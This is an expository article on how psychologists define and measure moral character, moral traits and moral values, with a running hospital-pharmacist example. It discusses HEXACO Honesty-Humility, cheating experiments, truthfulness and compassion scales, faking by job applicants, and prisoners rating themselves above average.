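# Moral character, moral traits and moral values in psychological measurement

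## What the three constructs mean

Psychologists who study how people differ morally try to measure three constructs: moral character, moral traits and moral values. Moral character is how morally good or bad a person is across all their moral traits. A moral trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in one morally relevant way, such as honesty or compassion. A moral value is a principle or goal that a person holds to be morally important, whether or not they act on it. Researchers cannot observe these constructs directly, so they infer them from questionnaire answers, ratings by acquaintances or behaviour.

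Philosophers have written about character since Plato and Aristotle. Their interest in it revived in the late twentieth century with the return of virtue ethics, the view that an act is right if a virtuous person would do it in the circumstances. Psychologists followed only recently. According to the handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025), personality psychologists avoided the topic for many years because they thought it too "value-laden" for a respectable science.

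A hypothetical example shows why the field needs more than one construct. Ruth, who runs a hospital pharmacy, thinks honesty is the most important thing in working life and tells every new employee so. She usually tells the truth, including by reporting her own dispensing errors and not padding her hours. But she gives the free weekends to two friends and the night shifts to everyone else, and when a colleague asks whether she is favouring her friends, she says yes. Ruth holds honesty as a value and has it as a trait, but she does badly on fairness. It is not obvious whether her character is good overall, and watching her for another year would probably not settle the question, because the answer depends on how much honesty and fairness each count.

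### Two definitions of moral character

Cohen and Morse (2014), in *Moral character*, an essay on ethical and unethical behaviour at work, define moral character as a person's disposition towards ethical or unethical thoughts, feelings and behaviour, or as "the subset of individual differences relevant to morality". These definitions are not equivalent. A single score at least makes sense for a disposition, because a person can have more or less of it, but not for a subset of individual differences, which is a list of the ways in which people vary.

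Cohen and Morse divide moral character into a motivational, an ability and an identity element. The motivational element is consideration of others, which means taking account of their needs and of how one's actions affect them. The ability element is self-regulation, which matters most for behaviour that is rewarding now but harmful later. The identity element is valuing morality and wanting to see oneself as a moral person. Because this last element is very close to a moral value, the boundary between moral character and moral values is likely to vary between authors.

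Fleeson and colleagues (2014) give a different definition, which Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) quote in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*. It covers the characteristics that describe a person's actions, thoughts, emotions and motivations, provided these are "relevant to right and wrong according to a relevant moral standard". The definition explicitly depends on a moral standard but does not specify which one.

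Neither definition settles what counts as ethical or how to weigh one ethical quality against another. Sun and Schwitzgebel observe that this openness let research go ahead while people still disagreed about morality, but also let each researcher define moral goodness according to their own preferences. As a result, researchers use a variety of measures that may not measure the same thing. The handbook chapter somewhat narrows what counts as moral by tying morality to informal public norms about serious matters of right and wrong, but it concedes that no definition is universally endorsed.

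How someone judges Ruth overall also depends on their moral theory. Someone who thinks of goodness as a balance of virtues will weigh her honesty against her favouritism. A consequentialist, who judges by results, would ask how the rota affects the night staff and perhaps their patients. A deontologist, who judges by duties, would ask which obligations she has broken. Sun and Schwitzgebel prefer the terms "general morality" and "overall moral goodness" because "character" already suggests a focus on virtues.

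### What makes a trait a moral one

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* quotes the psychologist Lawrence Pervin, who defined a personality trait as a disposition to behave that shows in "consistent patterns of functioning across a range of situations". A person can have a disposition without showing it at every moment, as a generous person is still generous while asleep. An honest person can also tell a lie and still be honest, because the disposition only makes truthful behaviour likely. But a trait must extend across situations, so a person who is truthful with friends but regularly lies to parents and teachers does not, on the ordinary understanding, have the trait of honesty.

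Philosophers usually distinguish moral traits from other traits by responsibility, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: a trait is moral if the person who has it deserves praise, gratitude, blame or resentment for having it. Most traits have nothing to do with morality. Preferring coffee to tea, for example, is a stable disposition, but it does not make anyone morally better or worse. A person can have a moral trait without acting on it. A man who would commit a serious crime if he were not afraid of the police has a vice even if he never commits one.

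Psychologists more often ask people which traits matter for judging morality. In a study described in the handbook chapter, participants rated how useful each of 170 traits is for judging a person's morality, warmth and abilities. They rated "honest", "trustworthy" and "principled" as more useful for judging morality than warmth, and "sociable" and "funny" as more useful for judging warmth. "Kind" and "humble" were useful for both, and "athletic" for neither. So a trait's moral relevance is distinct from its likeability, although the two overlap in words like "kind".

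Sun and Schwitzgebel report that Sun and Goodwin (2020) had undergraduates at two universities rate the moral relevance of various personality traits, and that the two groups' ratings correlated at r = .98. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one), so the two groups put the traits in almost the same order. They rated compassion, honesty and fairness as more morally relevant than anxiety, sociability and creativity. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin used this distinction to study what people want to change about themselves, collecting ratings from 800 people and from 958 informants who knew them well. Both the participants and the informants wanted less change in the more morally relevant traits than in the others, even after the analysis accounted for each person's current standing on the traits.

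The figure of .98 compares two groups of American students, so individuals within each group may still disagree, and both groups may differ from other people. PsyPost's news report *What traits make someone morally exceptional?* covers research in which participants agreed strongly about concerns with harm and fairness but much less about authority, loyalty, purity and religiosity. Their politics also influenced the ratings. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers whom Smith and Apicella (2020) studied, generally agree that effort and generosity bear on moral character. Some of the American students might be surprised to see effort included. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that a shared opinion can still be wrong, giving the example of slavery, which many societies once accepted. Ratings of moral relevance are good evidence about which traits a population treats as moral, but they cannot establish whether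 it is right to do so.

### Values, and how they differ from reasoning and judgement

Measuring values avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require judging whether a person's principles are good. Sun and Schwitzgebel define moral values as the principles and convictions that guide moral judgement and conduct, and they include them among the things psychologists can study without deciding who is actually moral. The widely used Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures values in this way. Activists for and against abortion may hold their values equally strongly and act on them with equal energy, while each side thinks the other immoral.

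Values guide behaviour but do not determine it. Some people eat meat while believing that it is wrong, a mismatch that psychologists call moral incongruence. Identifying it requires information about both the person's values and their behaviour. Ruth would be another example if she had said that fairness matters as much to her as honesty. If she thinks fairness is unimportant at work, her unfair rota is consistent with her values.

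Moral values are distinct from moral judgements and moral reasoning. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is wrong or that a person is bad. Moral reasoning is how people explain and justify those judgements.

Lawrence Kohlberg, whose interviews about moral dilemmas dominated the study of moral reasoning, wanted something more coherent than a "bag of virtues". He proposed that people in every culture move through stages in their capacity for moral judgement, as the National Academies' *Approaches to the Development of Character* (2017) recounts. These stages describe how someone thinks about a moral problem, so a person at a high stage may still be dishonest.

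People's judgments of an act can also differ from their judgments of the person who did it. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* (Westra, 2022) cites an experiment by Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier (2014) that compared hitting a coworker in anger with muttering a racial slur about a coworker. People may well think hitting is less permissible, but participants took the slur as a stronger sign of bad character.

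### Broad and narrow measures

Moral character and honesty differ in breadth, the range of behaviours and situations a construct covers. Hampson, Goldberg and John (1987) asked 45 British adults to rate the breadth of 573 words that describe people, defining breadth as the diversity of behaviours to which a trait refers. The British ratings correlated substantially with American ones. Sun and Schwitzgebel note that honesty and compassion are narrower than morality on these ratings.

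Questionnaire items show the difference. *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019), a blog post on Sun and Goodwin's study, quotes both "being a person of strong moral character" and "being a fair person". A pharmacist rating Ruth's fairness will think of the rota. Asked about her moral character, the same pharmacist might think of the rota, the errors she admitted or how she speaks to patients, and another pharmacist might choose differently.

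In the same 1987 data, broader adjectives also tended to be more socially desirable, as Hofstee (1995) discusses in *The relation between category breadth and social desirability*. Comparing broad with narrow terms may therefore partly mean comparing more flattering terms with less flattering ones.

A broad measure usually gives researchers more range but less precision. Psychologists call this the bandwidth-fidelity trade-off, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how it arises. Suppose that honesty, fairness, compassion and loyalty do not correlate with one another, and that four outcomes do not correlate with one another either. Each trait correlates at .40 with its own outcome (for example, honesty with accurate expense claims and fairness with even-handed rotas) and with none of the others.

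| Score | Accurate expense claims | Each of the other three outcomes | All four outcomes added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty alone | .40 | 0 | .20 |
| Average of all four traits | .20 | .20 | .40 |

The average is a composite, a score made by adding or averaging several narrower scores with chosen weights. It predicts every outcome, but at only half the strength, because three quarters of its variation is unrelated to that outcome. In general, the correlation is divided by the square root of the number of traits, here √4 = 2. But the last column shows that the composite predicts a broad record of conduct better than honesty alone does.

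The composite would lose less predictive power if the traits were correlated. If the four traits correlated with one another at .30, and expense claims still depended on honesty alone, the composite would correlate with claims at about .28 instead of .20. The strength of the correlations among moral traits therefore matters for choosing a measure as well as for theory.

A measure should therefore match what one wants to know. An employer who wants a truthful bookkeeper, for example, has little use for a moral character score. Sun and Schwitzgebel apply the principle to behaviour, suggesting that a few observed acts are better evidence about something like honesty on taxes than about honesty in general.

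### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or replaces its items with similar ones. The British breadth ratings were highly reliable. Reliability is necessary for most purposes but never sufficient. If Ruth gives herself top marks for fairness in both March and June, the measure looks reliable, but it may have recorded only how she likes to see herself.

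Validity concerns whether a score means what its users take it to mean, and it has two competing definitions. Borsboom and colleagues (2004) hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. On this definition, a test of overall moral character is invalid if there is no such thing. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. The same scores can therefore be adequate for one use and inadequate for another. Sun and Schwitzgebel give the example of crude ratings by informants, which would be enough to place Gandhi above Mussolini in a light magazine list but would be indefensible as grounds for refusing someone a job.

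For moral measures, the *Standards* definition is probably the more useful of the two because it requires researchers to state an interpretation before defending it. "Ruth describes herself as fair" and "Ruth is fair" are different interpretations of the same score, and evidence for the first is much easier to get. Borsboom and colleagues' definition is still useful for asking a different question, whether anything in the person produced the score.

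### Causes and summaries

That question matters most for moral character, because a moral character score can relate to the underlying traits in two ways. A reflective construct causes its indicators, the observable scores from which researchers infer it. If honesty is reflective, one underlying disposition makes Ruth both report her errors and fill in her hours correctly, and the two behaviours should tend to go together across people. A formative construct only summarises its indicators.

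The standard example of a formative construct is socioeconomic status, which researchers usually compute from income, education, occupational prestige and wealth. Someone who loses a well-paid job drops in socioeconomic status because their income has dropped, but their education stays the same. In a formative construct, the parts cause the total, whereas in a reflective construct, a change in the underlying attribute should affect all the parts.

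Moral character could be reflective or formative. If it is reflective, a general moral disposition contributes to honesty, fairness and compassion, and Ruth's mixture of high honesty and low fairness needs explaining. If it is formative, the traits could all be part of moral character without correlating at all, so her profile needs no explanation. Sun and Schwitzgebel leave the question open. They add that overall moral goodness could exist in the formative sense even if people had no robust traits, since a utilitarian might total the good and bad consequences of everything a person does.

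Researchers look for evidence on this with factor analysis, a family of methods that summarizes the correlations among many scores using a smaller number of dimensions, called factors. A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for what many trait scores have in common. Finding one would fit the reflective reading but not prove it. Income and education also correlate, but computing a factor from them would not mean that socioeconomic status causes anyone to earn a degree. Failing to find a general factor would be evidence against a common cause, but not against the formative reading. A researcher who adopted the formative reading would have to choose how much weight to give honesty and fairness, and Ruth's score would depend largely on that choice.

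## Measuring particular moral traits

A researcher who measures only honesty must still decide what the trait includes, even though they don't have to weigh it against fairness. The philosopher Christian Miller's account of honesty includes telling the truth, being appropriately forthcoming, keeping promises, and refraining from cheating and stealing. Existing questionnaires cover different parts of this list, and the most widely used one also covers modesty and the love of luxury.

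### Honesty-Humility

That questionnaire belongs to the HEXACO model, which describes personality on six broad dimensions: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. The older Big Five model has no separate dimension for honesty. Lee and Ashton write in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* that people with very high scores on Honesty-Humility avoid manipulating others for gain, feel little temptation to break rules, have no interest in lavish wealth and do not feel entitled to high status.

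Honesty-Humility has four narrower scales, called facets. Sincerity is being genuine with people rather than flattering them or pretending to like them to get favours. Fairness is avoiding fraud and corruption. Greed Avoidance is a lack of interest in luxury goods and signs of status, and Modesty is not thinking oneself superior or entitled to privileges. Modesty fits with the other facets because people who think they deserve more than others presumably find it easier to justify taking advantage of them.

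The facet names can be misleading. Fairness mostly concerns cheating and stealing, so Ruth, the hospital pharmacist who fills in her hours correctly but gives her friends the free weekends, might well score high on it. In one Fairness item, respondents say whether they would steal a million dollars if it were certain that nobody would ever find out. This condition removes fear of the police as a reason for saying no.

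Respondents rate how far they agree with each statement. In the 100-item version, each facet has four items and each of the six dimensions has sixteen. Agreeing with some items indicates a low level of the trait, so researchers reverse those answers before averaging. Heckman (2022) reports the scales' alphas, which estimate reliability from how strongly the items correlate. The alphas were in the .80s for all six dimensions, while those for self-reported facets averaged .70 in a student sample and .73 in an online one. Facet scores therefore measure an individual less precisely than dimension scores.

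### Honesty-Humility and cheating

Cheating is difficult to study because people who cheat usually hide it. In one common experiment, participants toss a coin or roll a die in private and report the result, knowing that a particular result earns money. The experimenter never learns whether a given person lied, but does know how often the winning result should come up by chance. If p is the chance of an honest win and d is the proportion of people prepared to lie, the expected proportion who report a win is

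d + (1 − d)p

Suppose that 26 people in 100 are prepared to lie about a coin toss, where p is 1/2. Then those 26 plus half of the other 74 should report a win, which makes 63. About half of the 26 would have won anyway, so d measures how many people were prepared to lie, not how many did.

*Who lies* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the raw data from 16 studies of this kind, with 5,002 responses from 4,855 people. All the studies measured Honesty-Humility and offered real money, usually five euros. The participants' average age was 41, so the results do not come mainly from students. Heck and colleagues estimated that 26.1% of people were prepared to lie, with a 95% credibility interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model) from 19.2% to 34.4%.

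People with higher Honesty-Humility scores were less likely to be prepared to lie. The odds roughly halved with each standard deviation increase in the score (odds ratio 0.53). The estimated probability fell from 38.1% for people one standard deviation below the mean to 14.8% for people one standard deviation above it. Heck and colleagues call this a medium to large effect. The score would still be of little use for identifying cheats, since even among people one standard deviation below the mean, about 62% were estimated not to be prepared to lie.

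Age and sex did not explain the result. Big Five Agreeableness, which covers kindness and cooperation, predicted honest reporting by itself (odds ratio 0.75), but not once Honesty-Humility was in the analysis. In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2025) returned to this question with 1,916 people, two paid measures of dishonesty and six versions of Agreeableness. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication* (2024), several versions predicted dishonesty, but none improved the prediction once Honesty-Humility was included, while adding Honesty-Humility improved the prediction from every version.

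This may be unsurprising if people who admit they would steal a million dollars are also likely to cheat for five euros. Heck and colleagues tested this possibility by analysing the facets separately.

| Facet | Odds ratio for dishonesty, facet alone | Odds ratio with the other three facets in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Greed Avoidance | 0.67 | 0.84 |
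| Modesty | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The figures are rough because they come from the 60-item version, which has only two or three items per facet. Still, Modesty, which concerns people's sense of their own importance, predicted dishonesty about as well as Fairness did, so overlap in wording cannot be the whole explanation. This result also makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of honesty, because part of its predictive power comes from how people feel about money and status.

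Participants might also have reported honestly to stay consistent with their earlier questionnaire answers. But the link was no weaker in the half of the studies where at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the cheating task. A more serious concern is that at least one of the four researchers had co-authored the studies behind thirteen of the sixteen data sets, so more tests by unconnected groups would be welcome.

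### Truthfulness

Because Honesty-Humility covers so much, someone can score high on it without being especially truthful. In Wheat and Furr's (2022) *Truth Beyond Measure*, participants judged that the Honesty-Humility items reflect other constructs more than truthfulness. Lee and Ashton would probably not object, because they see the trait as an unwillingness to deceive or exploit people for personal gain, not as an unconditional refusal to lie.

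Caleb Reynolds, Michael Furr and colleagues therefore developed a narrower scale, the Trait Truthful Communication Scale. They define truthful communication as the tendency to express one's beliefs accurately and faithfully. By this definition, a person who passes on a false rumour they believe is being truthful.

The team started with 148 candidate statements, had psychologists and philosophers review them, and ended with 15. Three concern the belief that truthful communication is right, three the wish that others know what one really thinks, and three the guilt or shame of misleading someone. The other six describe behaviour, three truthful and three deceptive. The score is the average of all 15 answers, after reversing the negative ones. Scores correlated at .75 over three weeks, making them about as stable as the HEXACO dimensions in the same sample.

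To test the scale's validity, six members of the team predicted how a good measure of truthfulness should correlate with 32 other scales. The predicted and observed correlations matched closely, at .96 in an American sample and .98 in a British one. This is good evidence that the scale fits its makers' definition, but weaker evidence about conduct, because the comparison scales were also self-reports.

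Another of their studies measured something a little closer to conduct. More than 500 people divided the previous day into episodes and rated how honest they had been in each. They described themselves as completely honest in 81% of the episodes they rated, which left little variation to predict. Their trait scores correlated at .23 with their average honesty across episodes.

Reynolds and colleagues also wrote a state scale, which measures how truthful a person was in one interaction. It has six statements about beliefs, motives and behaviour. When 199 people used it to describe situations they remembered, they reported less truthfulness if they had been trying to leave a conversation, get out of doing something or avoid blame. They reported more if they had been telling a story or delivering bad news. These goals accounted for about 20% of the variation in the answers.

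In another study, 181 people filled in the state scale up to twice a day for three weeks, and the trait scale accounted for 27% of the differences between their average scores. Honesty-Humility added nothing to this prediction. But the comparison somewhat favours the new trait scale, because its makers based the state items on the trait items.

### The VIA Inventory of Strengths

The VIA Inventory of Strengths also includes an honesty scale, but a looser one. Although VIA originally stood for "Values in Action", the inventory measures traits, because respondents say how far statements about their habits and dispositions describe them. Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman set out the classification behind it in 2004, grouping 24 character strengths under six virtues: wisdom, courage, humanity, justice, temperance and transcendence. The original inventory had 240 statements, ten for each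 strength.

Among the strengths, kindness, fairness and honesty are clearly moral traits, but humour, creativity and love of learning are harder to classify that way. The honesty items in a public-domain version concern keeping promises and living by one's own values, so someone who keeps every promise but often exaggerates could get a high score. In the American sample of Reynolds and colleagues, this version's integrity scale correlated with the truthfulness scale at .43 or more, so the two overlap but are not interchangeable.

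People who take the inventory usually receive a ranking of their strengths, which only compares those strengths with one another. If honesty ranks first for Ruth and fifth for a colleague, the colleague may still be more honest. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing scores instead of ranks. However, much of their work with the inventory concerns well-being, so it is less informative about moral conduct than the cheating studies.

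### Compassion, and giving in economic games

Compassion scales mostly measure feelings towards other people. The Compassion facet of the Big Five Inventory-2, a common personality questionnaire, has four items on whether someone is soft-hearted, sympathetic and helpful or cold and uncaring. The nearest equivalent in the HEXACO inventory is its Altruism scale. Lee and Ashton describe low scorers as not upset by the prospect of hurting others, and high scorers as generous towards those who are weak or in need.

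According to *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, altruism in the HEXACO model is split among Honesty-Humility, Emotionality and Agreeableness, and researchers leave it out when they calculate scores for the six dimensions. A researcher who uses Honesty-Humility as a general measure of morality will therefore miss much of compassion.

Other scales measure how often people help others. On the Self-Report Altruism Scale, which Philippe Rushton and colleagues published in 1981, respondents say how often they have done things such as giving directions to a stranger or donating blood. These answers are easier to check than reports of sympathy, but they depend on opportunity. For example, someone who cannot donate blood because of an illness will score lower, however compassionate they are.

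Psychologists often test such traits with economic games. In the dictator game, one participant receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined the research on personality and prosocial behaviour in games of this type, and found average correlations ranging from −.18 to .26, depending on the trait. Even a correlation of .26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in behaviour in the games, although a single decision in a game is a noisy measure of generosity.

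Most of the traits that predicted behaviour were clearly linked to something the games allow people to do, especially exploiting others. Thielmann and colleagues also found that both narrow and broad traits could account for prosocial behaviour. A smaller meta-analysis by Kline, Bankert and colleagues (2019), *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, covered 15 experiments and nearly 2,500 observations. It found that prosocial behaviour was positively associated with Agreeableness and, less expectedly, Openness.

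Several studies of the dictator game have linked fair splits to Honesty-Humility and to politeness, the part of Big Five Agreeableness that concerns respect for others. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie reported in 2017 that politeness predicted fair allocations but compassion did not, even though one might expect compassionate people to give the most. A plausible reason is that the stranger in the game is not suffering or in need, so a compassionate person has nothing in particular to respond to.

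In an earlier article by the same researchers, *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016), 560 participants played several games. Prosocial traits did not predict equal division, generosity and reciprocity in the same way, which supports the idea that different kinds of giving draw on different traits. Someone testing a compassion scale should probably use a task in which another person needs help.

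### Guilt proneness

Guilt proneness is the tendency to expect to feel bad about doing wrong. It differs from often feeling guilty, since people who expect to feel bad about lying may rarely lie and so have little to feel guilty about.

The Guilt and Shame Proneness scale, which Taya Cohen and colleagues published in 2011, consists of everyday situations with a possible reaction to each. In one, a shop assistant gives you too much change without noticing, and you keep it. Respondents rate how likely they would be to feel uncomfortable about this. Because nobody else knows about the money, embarrassment in front of others cannot explain the answer. Cohen and colleagues reported that guilt-prone people make fewer unethical business decisions and commit fewer delinquent acts.

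People who expect to feel guilty about doing wrong have a reason to behave well even when nobody is watching. Guilt proneness therefore appeals to psychologists who think a moral trait should include a motive as well as a pattern of behaviour.

### Does honesty need an honest motive?

A pharmacist who reports a dispensing error may do so because the patient ought to know, or because the stock count would expose the error anyway. Many virtue theorists hold that an honest act done from fear of punishment does not show honesty. Aristotle made a similar point about courage, saying that a man who defends his city out of a desire for fame does not act virtuously.

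This position allows more than one acceptable motive. An essay on honesty from the Templeton Foundation lists several reasons for telling the truth, including that it would be honest, and argues that it would be hard to fault the character of someone who acted on any of them. The remaining dispute is over which motives are acceptable. Fear of punishment is easy to exclude, but wanting to think of oneself as honest is a harder case because it is partly about oneself and partly about honesty.

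A person can also act from a good motive on one occasion without having the corresponding trait. The philosopher Arden Ali discusses Thomas Hurka's example of a companion who stops in the street to give $20 to someone in need, apparently out of concern for that person. Hurka holds that the act is fully praiseworthy even if the companion is usually mean to strangers. If he is right, people can deserve praise for a compassionate act without having the trait of compassion, and psychologists measuring the trait have to look for the motive on many occasions.

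Motives can matter in practice, even though the hospital wants to hear about errors and may not care why Ruth reports them. A pharmacist who reports errors only because she fears the stock count will reveal them has no reason to report one that the count would miss.

The cheating experiments provide some indirect evidence about whether fear keeps people honest. Heck and colleagues expected that people low in Honesty-Humility would cheat less if they were also anxious, because they would worry about the consequences even when nobody could catch them. The data clearly contradicted this. The researchers also expected people with low scores to cheat more when an honest win was likely, because a false claim would then look less suspicious, but they found evidence against that too. So neither fear nor concern about looking suspicious seems to explain why some people with low scores reported honestly,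 and the results do not establish what does.

### How questionnaires ask about motive

The simplest method is to remove the bad motive from the question, as in the items about the million dollars and the extra change. Another is to state the purpose in the item. In the *Lying in Everyday Situations (LiES) scale* (Hart, Jones and colleagues, 2019), respondents rate statements about lying to achieve something, such as escaping a conflict. Two people who lie equally often can then get different scores if they lie for different reasons.

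The truthfulness scale of Reynolds and colleagues includes direct statements about motives, beliefs and feelings, but the total score averages these with statements about behaviour. A person who always tells the truth but does not much care whether others know what they think could get the same total as a person who cares a great deal and sometimes lies. Separate scores for each group of three items would distinguish them, but the developers advise caution with these scores because most of the groups measure little beyond general truthfulness. The scale therefore takes motive into account but provides little information about any one person's motive. People may also be wrong about their own motives, or misreport them.

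In *Is doing good good enough?*, Furr and colleagues (2025) argue that moral praise depends on motivation, action, sacrifice and temptation (MAST). The coin-toss task measures the action and, in a small way, the sacrifice, since someone who honestly reports losing gives up five euros. It does not show whether that person was tempted.

It is not obvious whether temptation should count for or against someone. *Temptation and Virtue* (2025) describes experiments in which Starmans and Bloom (2016) told participants about two children who both did the right thing, such as tidying up their toys as promised. One child had wanted to go out and play instead, and the other had not. Participants were more likely to choose the tempted child as the better one. But McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Most people do not "value the struggle"*, found that most people judged those who overcame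 temptation to be less virtuous than those who never felt it. Their characters were adults, which may partly explain the difference, since people might give children credit for learning self-control.

Lee and Ashton describe people who score high on Honesty-Humility as feeling little temptation to break rules, which implies that it is better not to be tempted than to resist temptation. Aristotle also ranked the person who wants to do right above the one who has to force themselves. Anyone who has more admiration for people who struggle to do right will find that the scale scores some of them too low.

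Observers also infer motives from the setting. *Virtue Discounting* reports that people rate generous acts, and to a lesser extent fair ones, as less virtuous when others are watching. Participants distinguished principled motives from a wish to signal a good reputation, but the two correlated at only −.46, so they evidently thought a person could have both. A questionnaire that made respondents choose between a selfish and an unselfish motive would lose this information.

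### What narrower measures leave unsolved

Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that measures of compassion and honesty have serious problems, but milder ones than measures of overall moral goodness. The main advantage of measuring a single trait is that nobody has to weigh one virtue against another. Weighting is still a smaller problem within honesty, because a scale with three items on theft and one on lying in effect gives more weight to theft.

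Compassion scales cannot easily account for people's circumstances. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that giving away an unexpected $100 is a greater sacrifice for someone who needs it for their children's dental treatment, and that helping a male stranger may be riskier for a woman. A scale that counted acts of help would rate both people as less compassionate if they declined, even if they had good reasons.

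White lies are probably the hardest problem in measuring honesty. Reynolds and colleagues had 295 people rate a badly written essay, first for the researchers only. The participants then read that the writer had recently lost a close cousin, and rated the essay again for the writer to see. The researchers counted a higher second rating as a kind lie.

Neither Honesty-Humility (r = .11) nor truthfulness (r = −.07) reliably predicted kind lies on its own, but the two correlations differed. When the researchers analysed the traits together, people with higher Honesty-Humility told more kind lies and people with higher truthfulness told fewer. The effects were small, and together the traits accounted for only 3.5% of the variation. Neither trait predicted how truthful the participants' written comments were.

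Two reputable measures of honesty thus give opposite results for the same lie, though neither is in error. Honesty-Humility concerns lies that exploit people, and the participants who flattered a grieving writer gained nothing from it. The truthfulness scale concerns whether people say what they believe, and these participants did not. Other research has found that people sometimes consider such lies more ethical than the truth, so a lower truthfulness score does not necessarily indicate a worse person. Reynolds and colleagues give the more ordinary example of not mentioning your health problems when a coworker asks how you are. They accept that this may be good manners, but by their definition it can still count as a lapse in truthfulness.

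## What self-reports, acquaintances and observed behaviour each reveal

After deciding what honesty includes, a researcher must choose where to get evidence of it. People can describe themselves, acquaintances can describe them, or the researcher can observe what they do. These sources differ in what information they contain, what biases them and how much of a person's behaviour they cover.

Sun and Schwitzgebel used roughly this division between self-reports, acquaintances and observed behaviour to compare how well each could measure overall moral goodness. They rated informant reports, which come from people who know the person, by assuming a best case with several informants from different parts of the person's life.

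| Requirement | Self-report | Several informants | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information about the person | Probably met | Major difficulty | Not applicable |
| Unbiased impression of the person | Major difficulty | Significant difficulty | Not applicable |
| Willingness to report it truthfully | Major difficulty | Major difficulty | Not applicable |
| Coverage of the person's general tendencies | Probably met | Probably met | Significant difficulty |
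| Practical on a large scale | Probably met | Significant difficulty | Major difficulty |

The first three rows do not apply to behaviour because nobody has to form an opinion of the person, although someone may still have to interpret their actions. Sun and Schwitzgebel also considered biological measures, such as brain scans and genetic markers, but judged them too indirect or too noisy to reveal much about an individual's morality.

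### Self-reports and job applicants

People have more information about themselves than anyone else does, because they were present for everything they did and usually know something about why they did it. They can also summarise years of conduct in one answer.

However, people may be unable to admit to themselves that they behave badly, or they may know it and prefer not to say so. Such reluctance should matter less when nothing depends on the answer, but self-deception could bias even an anonymous survey.

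Job applicants have a reason to present themselves well. In *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model*, Anglim, Morse and colleagues (2017) used data from an Australian consultancy on 1,613 people who completed the 200-item HEXACO inventory while applying for a job. They compared these applicants with 1,613 people of similar age and sex who completed it for confidential research. On a five-point scale, applicants averaged 3.87 for Sincerity and non-applicants 3.61. For Fairness, which includes the question about stealing a million dollars, applicants averaged 4.55 and non-applicants 4.10.

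These differences correspond to d = 0.50 for Sincerity and d = 0.86 for Fairness, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If both groups' scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 0.86 would place the average applicant above about 80% of non-applicants.

The job application, rather than greater honesty among the applicants, accounted for nearly all of the difference in Honesty-Humility. The researchers checked this using a later study in which 260 of the applicants and 347 of the non-applicants completed a similar questionnaire purely for research, typically a year or more afterwards. The difference between these two smaller groups had originally been d = 0.68, but it was only 0.07 at follow-up.

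The share of applicants who faked is harder to estimate. Anglim and colleagues counted someone as faking if at least two of four desirable trait scores were clearly higher the first time than their later answers would suggest. With the main cut-off, 30.0% of applicants and 3.5% of non-applicants counted as faking. With the strictest cut-off, the figures were 7.3% and zero, so neither estimate gives the true rate of faking.

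Applicants' answers still contain useful information. In a study by Anglim, Lievens and colleagues (2018), 260 job applicants and 347 non-applicants answered a confidential survey about their conduct at work about 18 months after taking the inventory. People with higher Honesty-Humility scores reported less harmful behaviour, and the scores predicted conduct only slightly less well for applicants than for non-applicants. This is possible because inflation can raise everyone's score without greatly changing how they rank. An employer could therefore learn something by comparing applicants with one another, but should not compare them with averages from a research sample. The evidence would be stronger if it did not rely on people's own accounts of their conduct.

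Some people may also understate their virtues. Sun and Schwitzgebel note that calling oneself "extremely moral" can seem immodest or dishonest, and that someone applying for a sales job might think it wise to claim only moderate honesty.

Concern for reputation can also affect answers when no job is at stake. *Being good to look good* reports that people who described their moral character as strong judged wrongdoing more strictly and were more likely to behave morally. But those who cared about their reputation tended to judge other people more harshly than themselves. Self-reports of moral character therefore seem partly sincere and partly an attempt to look good.

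### Prisoners who think they are better than average

Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014), in *Behind bars but above the bar*, asked prisoners to compare themselves with other people on nine desirable traits. The participants were 85 inmates of a prison in south-east England, most serving sentences for violence or robbery (Jarrett, 2014, *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest*). They answered anonymously and in relative privacy, so they had little to gain from impressing anyone.

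The prisoners rated themselves above the average prisoner on every trait. They also rated themselves above the average member of the community on morality, kindness, honesty, trustworthiness and every other trait except law-abidingness, on which they considered themselves average.

Many studies have found that most people rate themselves above average on desirable traits. Most people could be right about this if a few very bad people pull the average down. Sedikides and colleagues studied prisoners because this explanation is unlikely to apply to them. They concluded that people's motivation to think well of themselves explains at least part of the effect.

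*Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners*, a follow-up by Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2020), examined how prisoners maintain this view. The researchers surveyed 85 male prisoners, most of whom had committed sexual offences, and 67 men from the community. The prisoners tended to see their own crimes as less planned and less in character than other prisoners' crimes. They also thought they had improved since their crimes. Those who emphasised this improvement more, or denied more about the crime, rated even their own worst trait more favourably relative to the average community member.

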